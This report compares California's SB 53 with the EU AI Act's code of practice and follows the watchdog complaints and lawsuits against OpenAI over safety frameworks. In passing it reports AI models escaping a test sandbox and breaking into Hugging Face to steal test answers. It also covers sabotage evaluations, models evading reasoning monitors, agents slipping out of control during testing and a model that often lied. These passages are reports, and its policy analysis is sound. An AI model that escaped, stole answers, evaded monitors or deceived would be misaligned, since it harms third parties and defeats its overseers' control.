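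An EU amendment to the Act that took effect on July 27, 2026 caused some confusion about whether it had postponed these rules. According to the law firm Cooley, it extended the deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, which a separate part of the Act covers. While the amendment was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that this delay would not directly affect enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reported that the amendment also gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the model's developer.

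The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their risk assessments in response.

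### The two regimes compared

The table shows what each regime requires for a large developer's new model. The EU entries are for a developer that has signed the safety and security chapter and isn't treating the model as similarly safe.

| Subject | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version tested** | Not required | Regulator only: scores across versions |
| **Safeguards active** | Not required | Regulator only: test settings, and the risk with and without safeguards |
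| **Elicitation** | Not required | Regulator only: methods and the testers' resources |
| **Timing of the report** | Public: by release | Regulator only: by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| **Threshold reasoning** | Public: general approach to thresholds, and a summary of the assessments and results | Regulator only: full justification and safety margin. Public, where necessary: high-level results |

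A developer may have to disclose more in California if it has promised to do so in its safety framework, or if leaving a fact out would make a statement misleading. New York and Illinois have also enacted transparency laws for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### A release tested on an earlier checkpoint

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in revenue releases a model in California and the EU on June 1. The developer ran its main biology test on a checkpoint from May 1, with safeguards off and five attempts per question. The checkpoint scored 55%, below the developer's threshold of 60%. The developer then trained the model for another month and didn't repeat the test.

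Under SB 53, the developer must publish its report by June 1. The report could state that the developer had assessed biological risk under its framework, that the model was below the threshold and that one outside organization had taken part. The developer wouldn't have to disclose the score, the threshold for this test or the May checkpoint.

That could change if the developer had promised in its framework to test the final version or report any differences, because it would then have broken its own rules and therefore the law. The ban on misleading statements could also apply. If the extra month of training added two points, the released model would score 57%, and omitting the checkpoint would probably not be material. If it added eight points, the model would score 63%, and the statement that it was below the threshold would be false. The developer could still argue that it had acted in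 good faith, and its argument would be much stronger if it had data from past releases showing that a month of late training usually adds only a point or two.

Under the EU code, the developer would have to give the AI Office the 55% score, the method, the number of attempts and any results for other versions. It would also have to explain why a five-point safety margin was enough to cover the extra month of training and any weakness in the elicitation. That would be hard without evidence from the final model, so the developer would have good reason to run at least a quick test on it. If the AI Office agreed, the developer could send the details of the test as late as the third week of June, but the justification would be due at once.

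The European public might get a summary saying that the developer had assessed biological risk and found it acceptable. An official in Brussels would then know about the May checkpoint, but customers in both places might not.

### Objections that the rules are too weak

California's legislators knew that SB 53 was a modest law. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor. Its supporters see it as a way to gather evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as one in which companies design their own risk management but must disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. The report calls the law a "critical first step" but concludes that California needs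 to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI.

SB 53 doesn't set up a state body to test models, and outsiders can verify little from a summary that omits testing conditions. The Attorney General can sue a company, but first needs some reason to suspect a violation.

In the EU, the AI Office receives the evidence but may not have enough people to check it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter had asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100. In November 2026, several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to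 be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Their concern is reasonable because a false score could be even harder to catch in a confidential report than in a public one, where any researcher can try to reproduce it.

### Objections that the rules are too burdensome

Meta called the EU code too restrictive and said it would take Europe "down the wrong path". xAI signed the chapter with the heaviest demands on testing but complained of "overreach" in the rest of the code. The testing chapter requires providers to supply results, methods, samples, justifications and regular updates, and usually to find qualified outside evaluators. Smaller companies can give less detail.

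The drafters wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but they worried that it would reach too many companies. They warned that hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier, could exceed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test. This is a stronger objection than Meta's, because requiring such reports for models that pose little extra risk would take up time at both the companies and the AI Office, which has a small staff.

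SB 53 is harder to call burdensome for a company that already publishes system cards, since a card can serve as the required report. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A better objection is that companies may have to follow slightly different rules in each state. SB 53 allows California to let companies follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting serious incidents, but not for the reports on new models.

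A company that has signed the EU code's safety and security chapter and sells the same model in California and Europe already has to document most of its testing conditions for the AI Office. This also weakens the argument that California would impose too much work by requiring those conditions in public reports.

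## The first complaints under SB 53

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group said OpenAI had ignored a rule in its own safety framework, which the law requires a large developer to follow. The complaint was not about a skipped report or a hidden score.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that it was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of the company's main cybersecurity tests. The clearest gain was in simulated network attacks, where it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it described the rating as a precaution.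 Fortune (2026) quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, more directly calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity brings added protections. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, lists tighter security, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, help for people who defend networks, and "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment". The dispute was about the last one. A model that is good at hacking and doesn't behave as its developer intends could sabotage the company's research or copy itself to systems outside the company, and filters on the public product wouldn't stop it.

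OpenAI described its safeguards against misuse at length in the card, but for internal use it mostly described work in progress. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this didn't prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". It added, "We recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous". OpenAI wrote that the wording could give the impression that the framework required the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It said it had meant to require them only when that level of ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI promised to clarify this in future versions.

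The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

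Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the defense. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release", and that he had read the documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's own view, that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed with Calvin. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

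#### The wording

The critics have the better argument about the framework's wording, because OpenAI conceded that a reader could interpret it as they did. An outsider who read the framework in January had no good reason to expect the autonomy condition. OpenAI could also have easily avoided the problem by changing its framework, as SB 53 allows. Instead it announced its interpretation in a note deep in the card, while the introduction described the launch as "activating the associated safeguards" and mentioned no exception.

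A court might still side with OpenAI. A judge might hesitate to penalize a company for following one of two reasonable readings of its safety framework. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but a safety framework isn't a contract. OpenAI also disclosed its interpretation on launch day, which makes it harder to argue that the company misled anyone, though it doesn't settle whether the company followed its rules.

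#### The evidence on autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks.

The card includes evidence on both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. On the other side, the security company Irregular gave the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge and sometimes had to restart it because it gave up or asked for hints. The model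 solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI also used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. For autonomy, it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability, although its autonomy tests were weaker. If it had applied the cautious standard to both, it would probably have needed the safeguards. It didn't explain in its discussion of internal deployment why the standards should differ.

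Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, told the model to sabotage machine-learning work. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on what a model can't do. OpenAI had made that kind of argument about autonomy. But Apollo's tasks were short, and it found the model rarely behaved deceptively without instructions.

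In July, OpenAI disclosed that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. They reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now". The incident shows how little time OpenAI had to develop the missing tests and safeguards before it needed them, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

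### A second framework

In May 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document separate from its Preparedness Framework. It designated the new document as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Nolan, who had described the company's safety commitments as legally binding in February, described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary in July.

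The February complaint would be harder to bring under OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework links a High rating to particular protections. In the new framework, OpenAI sorts models into risk tiers but promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" suited to the model and how the company releases it. The tables contain only descriptions of each tier and examples, although Fortune reported that each tier had its own mitigations. A false statement about the Preparedness Framework could still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about risk, but failing to follow the Preparedness Framework would no longer automatically break the law.

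Anthropic had made a similar move before the law took effect. According to Gallagher, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them. Its much more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

There is a reasonable case for having two documents. OpenAI wants to use the Preparedness Framework to develop new methods, and a company that risks a penalty for every missed promise may stop making ambitious ones. But the public then has to work out which promises the state can enforce, and it may not be able to enforce the most informative ones.

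### GPT-6 Astra and the missing tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. It pointed out that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September did not assign any of the new framework's risk tiers. Forlini (2026) confirmed in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the cards didn't mention the tiers. OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it had complied. It said it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

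The framework covers four categories of risk, and a missing tier matters more in some than in others.

| Category | Tiers defined | Nearest rating in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | High is close to Tier 2, and Critical to Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | High is close to Tier 2 for biological and chemical threats |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |
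| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | AI self-improvement covers part of it |

Readers can infer the cybersecurity tier because OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and its description of Tier 3 is nearly the same as its definition of Critical. OpenAI had no tiers to assign for harmful manipulation. It wrote that it was still developing a way to assess this risk and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Loss of control is the most serious omission because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating from which readers could infer the tier.

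#### What OpenAI promised to publish

OpenAI didn't explicitly promise to publish the tiers. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also wrote, without that qualification, that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept a risk. It promised to publish only "details of these assessments" at launch, in a system card or elsewhere. The missing tiers alone don't prove a violation, because OpenAI could have assigned every tier privately and met its commitment by publishing other details.

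The Midas Project has a stronger argument if it combines OpenAI's framework with SB 53. The law requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and loss of control is one of the risks it covers. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control. If it made that estimate for Astra, it owed the public a summary of the result, and otherwise it broke its own framework. The summary could be short, however, and the law doesn't require a company to express the result as a tier.

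OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reported that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, mainly in tests where OpenAI had instructed them to do so. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

The definition of Tier 2 for loss of control includes the ability to evade such monitoring, but it also requires a model to evade detection reliably across a variety of tests and match a human expert on complex, sustained work. A reader of the overview can't tell whether OpenAI thinks Astra meets that definition. OpenAI could have addressed this in a sentence, even if only to say that its exploratory tiers didn't yet allow a firm judgment.

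### Rules that developers write for themselves

Both complaints depend on wording that OpenAI chose. Johnston told Nolan in February that the law amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He meant that OpenAI had no excuse for falling short. Under such a law, a company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Some promises in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework would be almost impossible to break. For example, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it would comply even if it consulted none. If it had instead promised to have two outside teams test every new model for loss of control, the Attorney General could check whether it had done so.

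Vague promises were common before OpenAI wrote this document. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the group's best practice on each criterion.

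| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could score three times the median by adopting only commitments that at least one competitor had already made. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such language makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. They also noted that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

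The scores measure the companies' written commitments, not how safely they behave, so a company with careful but unwritten procedures would score badly. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, and they based their criteria on an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study. Some improvements in the score would not make a framework easier to enforce. But under SB 53, a company with few definite commitments may face less legal risk than one that scored higher.

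#### Precise rules and their costs

One of Gallagher's examples shows the value of a precise rule. In August 2025, before SB 53 was law, xAI published a rule that it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Because the rule gave a number, anyone could see that the score was over the limit, though xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

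Google's framework calls for a new assessment when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated version of Gemini's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a visual reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations applied to the update, and later told it that it had run additional ones. Whether Google followed its rule depends on what counts as a "material" increase, and on whether higher scores on visual puzzles are evidence about severe risks.

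Precise rules also have a drawback, because a company has a strong reason to conclude that its model is below a threshold if crossing it would mean an expensive pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, said that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute involved the same incentive on a smaller scale, since finding that the model had long-range autonomy would have required safeguards that OpenAI hadn't finished building.

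The policy analyst Dean Ball has said that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to know the best standards. He has since joined OpenAI, according to the author notes in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't want companies to write them either. She points to American financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. More auditing wouldn't fix the problem of companies writing their own standards, because an auditor who checked a company against a framework designed to be easy to satisfy would almost always approve it.

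The Carnegie report, which Ziosi co-wrote, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make in implementing the law. A framework that lets a company choose its tests, tiers and safeguards case by case gives government bodies little to verify. A requirement to state clearly which conditions trigger which safeguards would leave the technical choices to the developer, and it would have prevented the February dispute.

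### What California has done

By early December 2026, there was no sign of a penalty or public enforcement action based on either of the Midas Project's complaints. Attorney General Rob Bonta instead opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His department said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

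According to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI had revealed it voluntarily. OpenAI then asked California to amend the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted developers to be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. This requirement would apply before a model has a system card.

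On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but neither the caption nor the introductory allegations mention SB 53.

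The allegations still overlap with the Midas Project's. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models securely. He also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it gave investigators little beyond public material and redacted messages. No court has yet decided the lawsuit. If OpenAI did give investigators so little, even an official with subpoena power has had trouble learning what happened inside the company, and a watchdog group comparing a framework with a system card has far less information.

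Private groups can't seek SB 53's civil penalty. Four days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the groups want a court to halt further development. The title of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) indicates that they are also suing under that law, and the complaint opens with the Hugging Face break-in. No SB 53 claims over the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex or the missing tiers for Astra appear to have reached a court.
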